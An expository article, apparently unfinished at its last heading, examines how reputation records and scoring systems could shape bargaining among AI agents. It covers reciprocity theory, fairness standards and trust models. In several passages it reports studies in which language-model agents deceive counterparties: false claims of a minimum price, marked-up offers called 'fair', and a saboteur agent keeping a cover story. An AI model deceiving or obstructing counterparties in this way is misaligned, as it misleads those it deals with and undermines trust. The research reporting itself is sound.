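# Negotiation Reputation Among AI Agents: How a Record of Fair or Aggressive Deals Affects Who Will Transact

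## How agents bargain and why their past deals might matter

An AI agent's negotiation reputation is what other parties expect of it based on its earlier deals. An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals in digital environments on someone else's behalf, without step-by-step supervision. The person or organisation it negotiates for is its principal, and the agent or person on the other side is its counterparty. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economists' overview of such agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that people will soon use agents where they now hire a human negotiator or salesperson. Agents already trade real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 agents acting for the AI company's employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

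Haggling takes time, and most people stop early. An agent's running cost is computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore start negotiating sooner and continue longer, such as by starting in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027. Because bargaining costs agents little, they can also make many deals, and each deal can leave a record of the offers, the final terms, the refusals and the other side's rating. Together, these records form the agent's track record. A reputation score is a number that software computes from the track record to predict how the agent will behave. A reputation system is the rules and programs that collect the records, compute the scores and show them to others.

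### One sale, two prices

Suppose one agent is selling a used machine and another wants to buy it. The seller's best alternative is a dealer who would pay 60, and the buyer's is an equivalent machine elsewhere for 100. Neither side should accept terms worse than its alternative, so the seller's reservation value is 60 and the buyer's is 100. *What is Reservation Price?*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, explains how to find this limit by listing the plausible alternatives, estimating what each is worth, and working out the walk-away point from the best one. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, a glossary for a course at MIT, calls the distance between the two limits the bargaining range. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, the range is negative and there will be no sale unless at least one side changes its limit.

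The range here is 40, which is also the surplus, the total gain that the deal creates over both reservation values. At a price of 80, the seller and the buyer each gain 20. At 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5. Both deals are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change of price can help one side without hurting the other. Raising the price from 80 to 95 moves 15 from the buyer to the seller and leaves the surplus unchanged. Many people would call the equal split at 80 fair, though competing definitions of fairness can give other answers.

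Most real deals have more than one term, so how the parties bargain can change the size of the surplus as well as its division. In Rowe's example, the seller of a house may not care about the curtains and lawn furniture, while the buyer values them highly because they save time in the move. Including them is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one side gains and neither loses. The parties only find such trades if each learns what the other cares about. Rowe notes that bargaining from fixed positions can therefore miss these gains, even when it earns one party more in the short term.

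### A sale between strangers

Suppose the two agents are anonymous and know they will never meet again. If the seller's agent knew that the buyer's limit was 100, it could hold out for 99, and the buyer's agent would still do better by accepting than by walking away. Likewise, if the buyer's agent knew the seller's limit, it could hold out for 61. The agents' patience, information and skill determine which one gets the better deal.

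In practice neither side knows the other's limit, and a seller that insists on 105 ends up with the dealer's 60. Even strangers therefore have some reason for restraint, but only because they risk losing the deal. The seller's agent gains nothing by leaving the buyer 20 when the buyer would have settled for 5, and it would be giving away its principal's money.

### Meeting again, and being known

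When the same parties meet repeatedly, one may treat another well because that party has treated it well before, which is called direct reciprocity. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006), a biologist's review, shows that direct reciprocity can support cooperation only if *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the probability that the same two parties meet again, *c* is the cost to the cooperator of helping, and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. The larger the benefit relative to the cost, the lower the probability of another meeting can be.

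Nowak's rule fits some parts of a sale much better than others. If the buyer has paid in advance, shipping the machine costs the seller 60 (the dealer's price) and gives the buyer something worth 100. The cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.6, so under the rule a better than 60% chance of meeting again could be enough to support honest delivery. A price concession, however, is a pure transfer. Coming down from 95 to 80 costs the seller 15 and benefits the buyer by 15, so the ratio is 1. Since the chance of meeting again can't exceed 1, the rule doesn't support price concessions at all.

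Repeat dealing can still hold prices down in another way, because a buyer charged a high price may take its future purchases elsewhere. Suppose there is an even chance of another sale after each one, so a seller who keeps its customer makes two sales on average. Charging 80 then earns 2 × 20 = 40, while charging 95 earns 35 if the buyer pays once and leaves for good. If the chance of another sale is below three in seven, about 43%, charging 95 earns more. This all depends on the buyer really leaving. A buyer with no better option gives up a gain of 5 each time it refuses to pay 95. If it knows of another seller who reliably settles near 80, it loses nothing by leaving, and its reservation value in talks with the first seller drops from 100 to about 80.

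Most agents in a large market will never meet the same counterparty twice, a case covered by indirect reciprocity, which *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes as "I help you because you helped others". Nowak's condition has the same form as before, but with *q*, the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, in place of *w*. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money, because a good reputation earned with one party can be used with another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets of AI agents, similarly distinguishes trust that one agent places in another from trust that a whole community shares after pooling its members' experience.

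Zhu and colleagues model how a shared record affects whether self-interested agents help each other. No pair of agents meets more than once, and in each meeting one agent decides whether to give up *c* so that the other gets *b*. If only those two see what happened, agents never help, however long the game goes on. If everybody can see past conduct, or if recipients truthfully report it, helping can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behavior alone. In this equilibrium, donors help only recipients who have never refused anyone, so an agent that refuses loses help later. Agents must also give enough weight to the future for that loss to matter. Even a public record doesn't guarantee cooperation, because universal refusal is also an equilibrium. And if everyone knows when the last round will be, agents have no reason to help in that round, and therefore none in any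 earlier round.

Some language models don't behave like the self-interested agent in the theory. In the same paper's runs without shared reports, the older model GPT-4o mini still helped 36% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and LLaMA 4 Maverick never did.

Agents also need a rule for turning conduct into reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an assessment rule, which determines how a party's actions change its reputation, and an action rule, which determines how others treat a party with that reputation. Delivery is fairly easy to assess, because the machine either arrived or didn't. It is much harder to judge whether a price of 95 should count against the seller, because that depends on the buyer's and seller's reservation values, which outsiders never saw.

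### Three kinds of aggressive conduct

The word "aggressive" covers at least three sorts of behaviour in a negotiation, and they call for different responses.

A hard bargainer demands a large share and concedes slowly, but does not necessarily deceive anyone. In the example, it might open at 130, come down in small steps and close at 95. The buyer does poorly but still gains 5, so it should accept if it has no better option.

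An agent deceives by making false statements. For example, a seller's agent might claim that somebody else has offered 98 when nobody has, and the buyer pays 99 because it believes it has a rival. There is some evidence that this works. In *PieArena* (2026), a set of realistic negotiation scenarios for language agents, agents that lied more than their counterparties took a larger share of the surplus, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. This is an association within completed deals and doesn't prove that the lies caused the gains. The sensible defence against a liar is to check its claims, but this does little against a hard bargainer that has made none.

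Deliberate obstruction means pretending to bargain while trying to prevent a deal. For example, the seller's principal may only want to keep the buyer busy while a competitor buys up the other machines. The seller won't accept any price, so the buyer's best move is to leave.

American labour law has long had to distinguish hard bargaining from obstruction. According to *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, guidance from the NLRB, the federal board that oversees dealings between employers and unions, an employer may bargain hard as long as it seeks agreement in good faith. It may not engage in "surface" bargaining, in which it only pretends to negotiate. The board considers all the circumstances to decide whether an employer was bargaining hard but lawfully or trying to prevent any agreement. This is difficult even for professionals who have the full history. The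 law firm Proskauer describes a case in which an administrative law judge found that an employer had bargained in bad faith, but a majority of the board reversed the judge and dismissed the complaint.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate over five issues with four options each, where a deal needed four of the five votes. An ordinary agent counted any deal as a success if it beat its best alternative and preserved its main priorities. A hard-bargaining agent set a higher bar and gave way only as evidence built up that the others wouldn't offer more. One agent secretly preferred that no deal happen and had instructions to keep its public explanations consistent with its cover story. The honest agents couldn't directly tell whether a vote against a proposal was sabotage or came from a demanding but honest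 party. However, agents that kept trust scores on one another identified the saboteur within a few games. This result supports keeping records, since they can help distinguish kinds of conduct that look identical in a single refusal.

### Bargaining fairly and delivering what was agreed

A record of completed deliveries does not show how an agent bargains. Suppose one seller's agent pushes the price to 95 and ships the machine on time and in perfect condition, while another agrees to 80 and ships nothing. The record would rightly place the first far ahead of the second, but it would contain no information about how either one negotiated. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could carry digitally signed credentials, and their examples include separate ones for successfully completing transactions and for implementing fair resource allocation. The NLRB guidance likewise lists refusing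 to sign an agreed contract as a separate offence from bad-faith bargaining.

Keeping a promise to deliver usually gives the buyer more than the seller gives up, which is the situation the theory of reciprocity describes. Conceding on price only moves value from one side to the other. So evidence that ratings make sellers more reliable is not yet a reason to think ratings would make them bargain less aggressively.

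A record of fair or aggressive deals does not show whether an agent served its own principal well. A seller's agent that always settles for a low price would be popular with buyers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents that bargain on their users' behalf, similarly concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove the agent represented its user faithfully.

### The argument in five premises

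Tomašev and colleagues expect that under a robust reputation system the long-term benefits of good standing would outweigh what an agent could gain at once by selfish or deceitful acts, provided that the right institutions are in place. For bargaining, the argument needs five premises:

1. Other parties can observe an agent's past deals.
2. Those deals predict how the agent will bargain next time.
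3. Counterparties can choose whom to deal with.
4. Given the choice, they prefer agents that have bargained fairly.
5. The business that an aggressive agent loses is worth more than the larger share it takes from each deal.

If all five conditions hold, fair dealing is worthwhile even for an agent built only to maximise its principal's gain. Each condition can fail, and if any one does, the argument no longer holds.

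Others can't observe an agent's past deals when bargaining is private or the parties are anonymous. Anonymity has legitimate uses. Shahidi and colleagues cite Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners would not raise their prices. Agents could make such concealment routine. Even when past deals are visible, they no longer predict an agent's behavior if its operator rewrites its instructions or swaps its underlying model while keeping the old name and record.

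Buyers can't choose between sellers when there is only one, or when someone else makes the choice for them. The same economists warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer customers towards the platform's preferred options, regardless of the sellers' records.

The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds. A buyer may reasonably choose a hard bargainer who sells a better machine. A reputation for toughness can also make people concede before bargaining starts. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School cautions that negotiators who expect a competitive opponent may lower their reservation price unnecessarily.

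The fifth premise depends on how many customers an aggressive seller loses. In the example, the seller earns 140 from either seven sales at 80 or four sales at 95. An aggressive seller therefore has to lose more than three of every seven customers before fair dealing earns more, and a mildly bad reputation may not drive away that many. *PieArena* gives some indication of how much well-regarded agents give up. An agent's share of the surplus was about 1.8 percentage points smaller for each standard deviation by which its reputation exceeded its counterparty's. This figure covers only completed deals, so it leaves out any business lost to a poor reputation.

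## What makes a deal fair and how much of it a record can show

A reputation system needs a standard of fairness to mark an agent's past deals as fair or aggressive. Economists have proposed several, which mostly agree when the parties are bargaining only over price. If the seller will take no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100, three well-known rules all give a price of 80. The standards give different results when a deal has more terms and the parties can't compensate each other in cash.

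### Five standards applied to one contract

Suppose a standing contract fixes the machine's price, and the two agents only have to settle delivery and warranty. Delivery can take up to 7 weeks longer than the seller's fastest. Each week of delay costs the buyer 10 and saves the seller 2. The warranty can run for up to 14 months, and each month is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller 2. With *w* weeks of delay and *m* months of warranty, the gains over no deal are:

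- buyer: 70 − 10*w* + *m*
- seller: 28 + 2*w* − 2*m*

Under the weakest standard, a deal is fair if it is a Pareto improvement over no deal. Every possible combination here meets that standard, including 7 weeks without a warranty, which gives the buyer a gain of 0 and the seller a gain of 42.

Pareto efficiency is stricter. If the agents meet halfway on both terms, with a 3.5-week delay and a 7-month warranty, the buyer gains 42 and the seller 21. With no delay or warranty, the buyer would gain 70 and the seller 28. A deal in this example is efficient only if it leaves out the delay, the warranty or both.

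That still leaves many efficient deals. Equal division means choosing the one that gives both sides the same gain. That deal has 3.5 weeks of delay and no warranty, and each side gains 35.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one. A deal with no delay and no warranty gives 70 × 28 = 1,960, and no other combination gives a larger product.

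The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient deal that gives each side the same fraction of its maximum gain, which is the most it could get without leaving the other side worse off than with no deal. Here the maximum is 84 for the buyer and 42 for the seller. The solution is one week of delay and no warranty, which gives the buyer 60 and the seller 30, or five-sevenths of each maximum.

| Delay (weeks) | Warranty (months) | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total | Product | Picked by |
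|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 7 | 42 | 21 | 63 | 882 | none (halfway on each term) |
| 3.5 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 1,225 | equal division |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 1,800 | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 28 | 98 | 1,960 | Nash |

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule differ on whether options that nobody takes should affect the deal. Suppose the seller stops offering warranties, which neither rule had included in its deal. Nash's rule still gives the buyer 70 and the seller 28, because removing an option it would not have picked doesn't change its result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky result moves to 52.5 for the buyer and 31.5 for the seller, because the buyer's best possible result drops from 84 to 70. Equal division has a different weakness, which is that it gives the seller 7 more than Nash's deal but leaves the buyer with 35 less.

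If the agents can also change the price, all three rules pick the same deal. The agents would choose fast delivery without a warranty, which creates the largest total gain, and raise the price by 21 so that each gains 49.

### Which deals a score would reward

Any voluntary, informed deal passes the first test, because each side agrees only if it expects to do at least as well as it would without the deal. Prices of 61 and 99 both pass, so a score that counts Pareto improvements can't distinguish a generous seller from a grasping one.

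The test does identify agents that accept deals worse than walking away, and some agents do accept them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller. In one version, untrained buyers paid slightly more than their limit on average, whereas they had kept 63% of the surplus against an untrained seller.

Efficiency can't rank sellers who bargain only over price, since every price between the two sides' limits is efficient. It is a more useful test when a deal has more terms, and language-model agents mostly fail it. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but the agents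 missed it in 76.6% of deals.

Such failures are weak evidence of bad conduct. Finding an efficient deal takes both agents, and the outcome doesn't show which one prevented it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) also notes that rational negotiators with private information generally can't reach efficient deals, because each has a reason to withhold information. An agent with a poor efficiency record may only be protecting its principal's confidential information.

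Efficient deals aren't necessarily balanced either. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 160 tasks in settings such as apartment rental and food delivery, and the average deal left between 33% and 43% of the possible surplus unclaimed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to full efficiency in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. But only 8.5% of Claude's deals and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both close to fully efficient and reasonably balanced, by a test that accepts splits of up to about 72 to 28 when a deal is fully efficient. No model exceeded 8.9%. A marketplace that scored only efficiency would have put Claude well ahead of GPT-5.4, a lead that would almost disappear if it scored balance too.

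A score that measures how equal the gains are can favor a deal that is worse for both sides. Suppose one possible deal gives each side a gain of 50, and another gives one side 70 and the other 60. The score ranks the first deal higher, although both sides gain more from the second. A score that multiplies the gains ranks the second deal higher (4,200 against 2,500).

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) measures fairness as equality. A sale scores 1 minus a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the price and the midpoint of the two parties' values. If no sale takes place, the score is also 1. This does little harm in the study because it measures efficiency separately, but an agent whose reputation rested on this score alone could keep a perfect record by never agreeing to anything.

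Agents sometimes settle for an even split when another division would give a better joint result. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents shared a pool of resources such as wood and stone, which each agent needed in different amounts for its private projects. Both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of 2,880 rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Equal quantities are not equal gains, so this isn't exactly the 50–50 case, but the agents took the same shortcut of splitting things evenly instead of finding out what each one needed. When the researchers revealed both sides' projects in advance for one pairing of models, even splits that fell short of the best joint result dropped from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds.

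A series of unequal deals can also be fair overall if the parties take turns doing better. Yao and colleagues rarely saw this. The advantage passed from one agent to the other between only 16.3% of consecutive rounds, and it almost never alternated through all four rounds. Still, two agents that did take turns would get lower fairness scores if each deal were graded separately.

People seem to give equality less weight than it would have in a score of this kind. In the experiments in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), subjects avoided an equal outcome when another one was better for both. Many pairs also chose an unequal outcome with a larger total over an equal one that was Pareto-efficient. That is roughly the choice between 35–35 and 70–28 in the contract above.

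### The same price from different bargains

Applying any of these standards requires knowing the parties' gains, but a record usually holds only prices and terms. A log entry showing that the machine sold for 80 is consistent with very different splits of the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives the usual formula for the seller's share, (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), where *p* is the price, *s* the seller's limit and *b* the buyer's. If the limits were 60 and 100, the seller took 20 of 40, an even split. If the seller could have got 78 elsewhere, its limit was 78 and it took only 2 of 22, or 9%, so the buyer bargained hard. If the seller's limit was 60 but the buyer's was only 82, the seller took 20 of 22, or 91%.

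Researchers can measure fairness because they set each side's limits themselves. The surplus shares in *PieArena*, for example, come from scenarios in which the experimenters knew what each side could accept. A real marketplace has no record of these limits, and the parties have good reasons not to disclose them.

A long record helps somewhat. If a seller has sold fifty identical machines at an average of 92 while its competitors average 80, it may bargain hard, but it may also have higher costs or include better service. The record is also skewed, because a tough seller loses buyers with low limits and its completed sales come disproportionately from buyers who could afford to pay more. For one-off goods, there are no comparable sales.

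### Marked-up offers with fair words

Without the limits, a reputation system has to use other signs of how an agent bargained, such as what the counterparty thought, how the offers moved or what the agents said about their costs. The main May 2026 experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues are a good test of these signs because the researchers knew the true limits.

Five language models each played both buyer and seller for ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a loaf of bread. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always worth making. In each of up to six rounds, both agents submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, the sale closed at the midpoint of the two prices. There were four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew just its own. An agent that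 didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations per condition, for a total of 1,600 across all five models.

In one negotiation where only the seller knew both limits, it offered $1.95 as a "fair price", 51% above its own limit of $1.29. The study doesn't count how often sellers used the word "fair", but another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the agents' honesty based on the conversation and both limits. On a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), agents who knew both limits averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, close to "misleading but technically true".

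The measured rate of lying depends heavily on the judge. In a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 rated about 78% of sellers as misleading and 3% as outright liars. On the same sample, GLM 5.2 rated 13% as liars and Claude Fable 5 rated 25%. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations by hand without seeing the judges' scores and was stricter than all three, so the 3% is probably too low.

A markup over cost doesn't show whether $1.95 was fair, though. If the buyer's limit had been $2.61, that price would have split the surplus in half, but if the limit had been $2.10, the seller would have taken 81% of it.

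Misleading the other side didn't help, either. With all five models, agents who didn't know the other side's limit took most of the surplus, although standard theory predicts that an agent who knows both limits will do so. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the surplus, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this mostly to the offers. The uninformed agents opened with extreme demands, while the informed ones opened more softly and conceded more. These results all come from models bargaining with copies of themselves over cheap goods, so they may not hold for other pairings.

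Ratings by the counterparty are one of the obvious signs of a fair deal, but they can be badly misleading. A buyer can rate how the talks felt and whether the price was below its limit, but it doesn't know how much the seller made. A buyer who got 70% of the surplus from a misleading seller and a buyer who paid far too much to a pleasant one might well give the same rating. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people also didn't notice when their agents got them worse deals.

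A log of offers shows exactly how far each side moved, but a large concession may only reflect a high opening offer. On the machine's scale of 60 to 100, the average offers in this study show that a seller who knew both limits, facing a buyer who also did, opened at about 95 and came down by 17 to a last offer of 78. A seller who didn't know the buyer's limit opened at about 118 and came down by 33 to 85. A score that rewarded concessions would favour the second seller, who conceded almost twice as much but still asked for more at the end. It would also give every agent a reason to open higher.

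Disclosed valuations would solve the problem if they were true. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller negotiating over a loaf of bread claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30, when its real limit was $1.32. It sold the loaf for $2.30 to a buyer whose limit was $2.64. Anyone who believed the seller would conclude that it had made nothing on the sale, when it had taken 74% of the surplus. Some agents do disclose their limits honestly. A GPT-5.2 seller of bananas revealed its true limit of $1.20 and still sold at $1.55, keeping 44% of the surplus. But if a score depends on stated limits, sellers have another reason to overstate their costs, because it makes their prices look more generous.

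The tone of an agent's messages is a poor guide to whether its offer is fair. In two negotiations over a bag of salt, an untrained Qwen3-8B seller and a version trained for profit against itself both talked about a fair price. The untrained seller asked for $5.50, while the trained one wrote "I'm looking for a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17.

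### Proving that an agent followed a fair rule

Another approach is to have agents commit to a fair rule and prove that they followed it. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, studies this in a mathematical model from July 2026, with no experiment. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent each estimate what a good is worth to the buyer, using different data. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of that value, so its price is (1 − η) times its own estimate, *m*S. The buyer's principal requires a share σ, so its agent pays at most (1 − σ) times its own estimate, *m*B. They can trade only if

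(1 − η)*m*S ≤ (1 − σ)*m*B

Suppose both principals choose 20%. The buyer's agent values the machine at 100 and will pay up to 80. The seller's agent values it at 110 and asks for 88. The sale fails, even though both sides want the same division, both follow their rules exactly, and any price between 60 and 100 would leave both better off. With equal shares, any overestimate by the seller prevents a sale. If the seller promised 30% instead, its price would be 77 and the machine would sell.

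Neither agent in this failed negotiation acted aggressively, but a record of it would look to the buyer like a seller demanding more than was fair, and to the seller like a buyer turning down a fair offer.

Proof helps only if it covers the point in dispute. Xie separates evidence about the seller's estimate from evidence that the seller's agent followed its rule. If the buyer suspects that 88 is just the highest price the seller thought it could get, proof that the agent applied the 20% rule removes the suspicion. The buyer's agent may still believe that the machine is worth 100. To change that belief, the seller would have to show the evidence behind its estimate of 110. If the seller promises 10% while the buyer insists on 20%, neither kind of proof resolves the disagreement.

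Where suspicion is the main obstacle, proof can make both sides less defensive. In a worked example, Xie compares a market without proof with one where the seller can prove that it followed its rule. Without proof, the buyer's principal demands 25% of the value and the seller keeps the freedom to charge a higher price. With proof, the demand falls to 5%, the seller commits to the lower price, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099 before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that such a shift is possible, and the example makes the strong assumption that proof raises the share of the seller's restraint that counts towards future business from 20% to 100%.

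Proof can also hurt buyers. Evidence that the seller's estimate really was high may persuade a buyer to pay more without making the trade more valuable, so sellers may supply too much of this evidence and too little of the other kind.

Xie notes that nobody can verify a seller's claim to leave the buyer a share of the true surplus, because the true value isn't observable. A seller can only prove things such as a public list price, a price cap tied to a declared benchmark, the data its agent was allowed to use, or that it applied one rule to a whole class of customers. Proof that the agent followed its rule doesn't establish that the rule is fair.

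The model also includes a record of how far each offer exceeds the buyer's cap. An offer above the cap makes future sales harder if it can be traced to the seller, even if the buyer rejects it. If the buyer commits to a cap in advance, software could calculate the excess without revealing the cap to the seller. This is more informative than a list of prices, since an offer of 88 exceeds a cap of 80 but not one of 95. But the buyer chooses the cap. If the buyer's principal insists on half of the machine's value, the cap is 50, and a seller that needs 60 just to match the dealer's offer will be recorded as overcharging.

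## How past deals become a score and a score decides who meets whom

A reputation system turns this kind of flawed evidence into a score that a counterparty can use. It records events, rates each one, combines the ratings, gives old reports less weight, allows for unreliable reporters and shows the result. An agent or a marketplace then acts on it. The design choices at each step can change which sellers the same buyers are sent to.

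### From a deal to a number

Payments are the easiest events to record. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million payments that AI agents made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets software pay within an ordinary web request. The median payment was one cent. Agents rarely rate such purchases, and the paper reports fewer than 4,000 voluntary ratings on public blockchain registries. But a payment shows only that a deal took place and at what price. To score bargaining, a system also needs the offers and the failed talks, which the marketplace or the agents have to log.

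Next, someone has to judge whether an event counts for or against the agent. Many systems allow only a yes or no, for example on whether the agent fulfilled its contract. This works better for judging delivery than for judging bargaining. De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) point out in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* that "cooperation" and "defection" become relative when offers can take any value. An offer that is cooperative in one setting may be naive in another.

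In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) let buyers report partial satisfaction. A buyer gives a rating *v* between −1 and 1, and the system counts it as (1 + *v*)/2 of a good report and (1 − *v*)/2 of a bad one. If a buyer who paid 95 for the machine gives a rating of −0.5, the seller receives 0.25 of a good report and 0.75 of a bad one. Sarker and colleagues adapted this system to language models by having the model count good and bad conduct after each game.

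The beta system then adds up all the good reports (*r*) and all the bad ones (*s*) and calculates

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula assumes the agent has an unknown probability *p* of behaving well. Before any reports arrive, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad reports, the likelihood of each value is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. This is a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. In effect, every agent starts with one good report and one bad one.

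An agent with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, while one with 80 good and 20 bad scores 81/102, or about 0.79. Both have 80% good reports, but the formula pulls the shorter record further towards 0.5, the score a newcomer gets. Simpler systems can do much worse. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes eBay's system as adding up six months of ratings of +1, 0 and −1. A trader with 100 good and 50 bad ratings would get the same total as one with 50 good and none bad, whereas the beta system gives them 0.66 and 0.98.

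A score alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a model of trust between software agents, adds a measure of confidence, the share of the beta distribution within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 58% for the agent with ten reports and about 99% for the one with a hundred.

### Forgetting old reports

The beta model assumes that the probability of good behaviour never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) notes. That is a poor assumption for an AI agent whose operator can replace its model overnight. Jøsang and Ismail allow for changing behaviour by adding a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. When a report arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by λ before adding the new one. If λ is 1, all reports count equally, and if λ is 0, only the latest counts.

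If λ is 0.9, an agent that gets 8 good reports followed by 2 bad ones has a score of 0.66. If the 2 bad reports came first, its score is 0.79. Without forgetting, its score is 0.75 in either order.

Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. With λ at 0.9, no run of good reports can bring *r* above 10, so the score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. At λ = 0 the ceiling is two-thirds. With a low factor, the score reflects a change in behaviour sooner, but an agent with a thousand fair deals scores nearly the same as one with twenty.

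This method discounts old reports only as new ones arrive, so an agent that stops trading keeps its score indefinitely. Huynh and colleagues' own model, FIRE, discounts ratings by age. In their tests, a rating lost half its weight every five rounds. FIRE's score is a weighted average of the ratings, so when they all age together the score stays the same, but the model's measure of reliability falls. An agent returning after a long break would keep its old score, but with a lower reliability value because the evidence is old.

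### Deciding whose reports to believe

Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to reports from agents with good reputations. Under their formula, one good report from an agent that has received 8 good and 2 bad reports counts as 0.57 of a report. A report from a newcomer counts as zero, so a seller could mistreat newcomers without affecting its score. The method also assumes that agents who trade well report honestly, which isn't necessarily true.

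TRAVOS checks a witness's accuracy directly. An agent starts with its own experience of a seller and asks others only if its confidence is too low. Suppose a witness rates the seller at 0.9. The agent looks at ten earlier occasions when this witness gave a rating between 0.8 and 1, and at how its own deals with those sellers turned out. If all ten deals went well, TRAVOS estimates the witness's accuracy at about 91% and lowers the rating slightly, to 0.87. If only five went well, it estimates the accuracy at about 1%, and the rating ends up almost exactly at the neutral 0.5.

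This is particularly useful for bargaining, because sellers may treat customers differently. If a seller is generous only to large customers, a large customer's truthful report of that generosity can mislead a small buyer as much as a lie would. TRAVOS discounts both in the same way, because it compares reports with the buyer's own results, regardless of why they differ.

Teacy and colleagues tested the method on 101 simulated providers, with 20 witnesses. Its estimates were better than guessing 0.5 for every provider when half of the witnesses lied, but worse when all of them did. It did at least as well against liars as a version of the beta system that discards reports far from the majority view. However, the buyer has to deal with the same witnesses repeatedly to learn which ones to ignore, and the model assumes that providers don't change over time.

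FIRE combines the agent's own experience, reports from witnesses, rules about roles (such as trusting agents with the same owner) and signed references that the seller supplies. Each source's weight is its general importance times its reliability in the case at hand. Reliability rises with the number and freshness of the ratings and falls when the ratings disagree.

In the tests, a buyer's own experience had an importance of 2, witness reports 1 and references 0.5. Suppose a buyer has had one poor deal with a seller, which it rates at −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a reliability of 0.5. Witnesses rate the seller at 0.4 with a reliability of 0.8, and its references average 0.9 with a reliability of 0.9. Multiplying importance by reliability gives weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.45. The overall rating is the weighted average, 0.14, in which the excellent references just offset the one poor deal.

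References get the least weight because a sensible seller shows only its best ones, but they still helped buyers learn much faster. In a simulated market, about half of the 100 providers were bad or erratic, and service was worth between −10 and 10 to the buyer. By their tenth purchase, buyers who used references as well as experience and witnesses gained 5.89 on average, against 2.57 for buyers without references. This result may not carry over to a market where sellers bargain and some reporters lie, because Huynh and colleagues assumed that everyone reported honestly and their providers differed in quality of service.

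### Records that agents carry with them

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's reputation should be a portfolio of the signed credentials described earlier. An issuer, such as a marketplace, signs a statement about a seller's record. The seller's agent stores the statement and shows it to a future buyer's agent, which checks the signature and relies on the statement only if it trusts the issuer. Each agent would also have a permanent identifier that no single platform controls, so it could take its record from one market to another. Regulators could revoke credentials or make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

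A buyer could then check the credentials relevant to its purchase instead of one overall score. The paper also describes cryptographic proofs that let an agent show it meets a requirement without revealing the details. A seller might use one to show that its score is above a buyer's minimum while keeping its past prices private.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed this design but did not test it. As with FIRE's references, an agent can leave out its unflattering credentials. A marketplace could reduce this problem by issuing one credential that covers all of a seller's deals in a given year. A signature also proves only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it. Before signing a credential for "implementing fair resource allocation", the issuer would still need to judge whether the deals were fair, usually without knowing either side's reservation value.

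### Four ways to choose a seller

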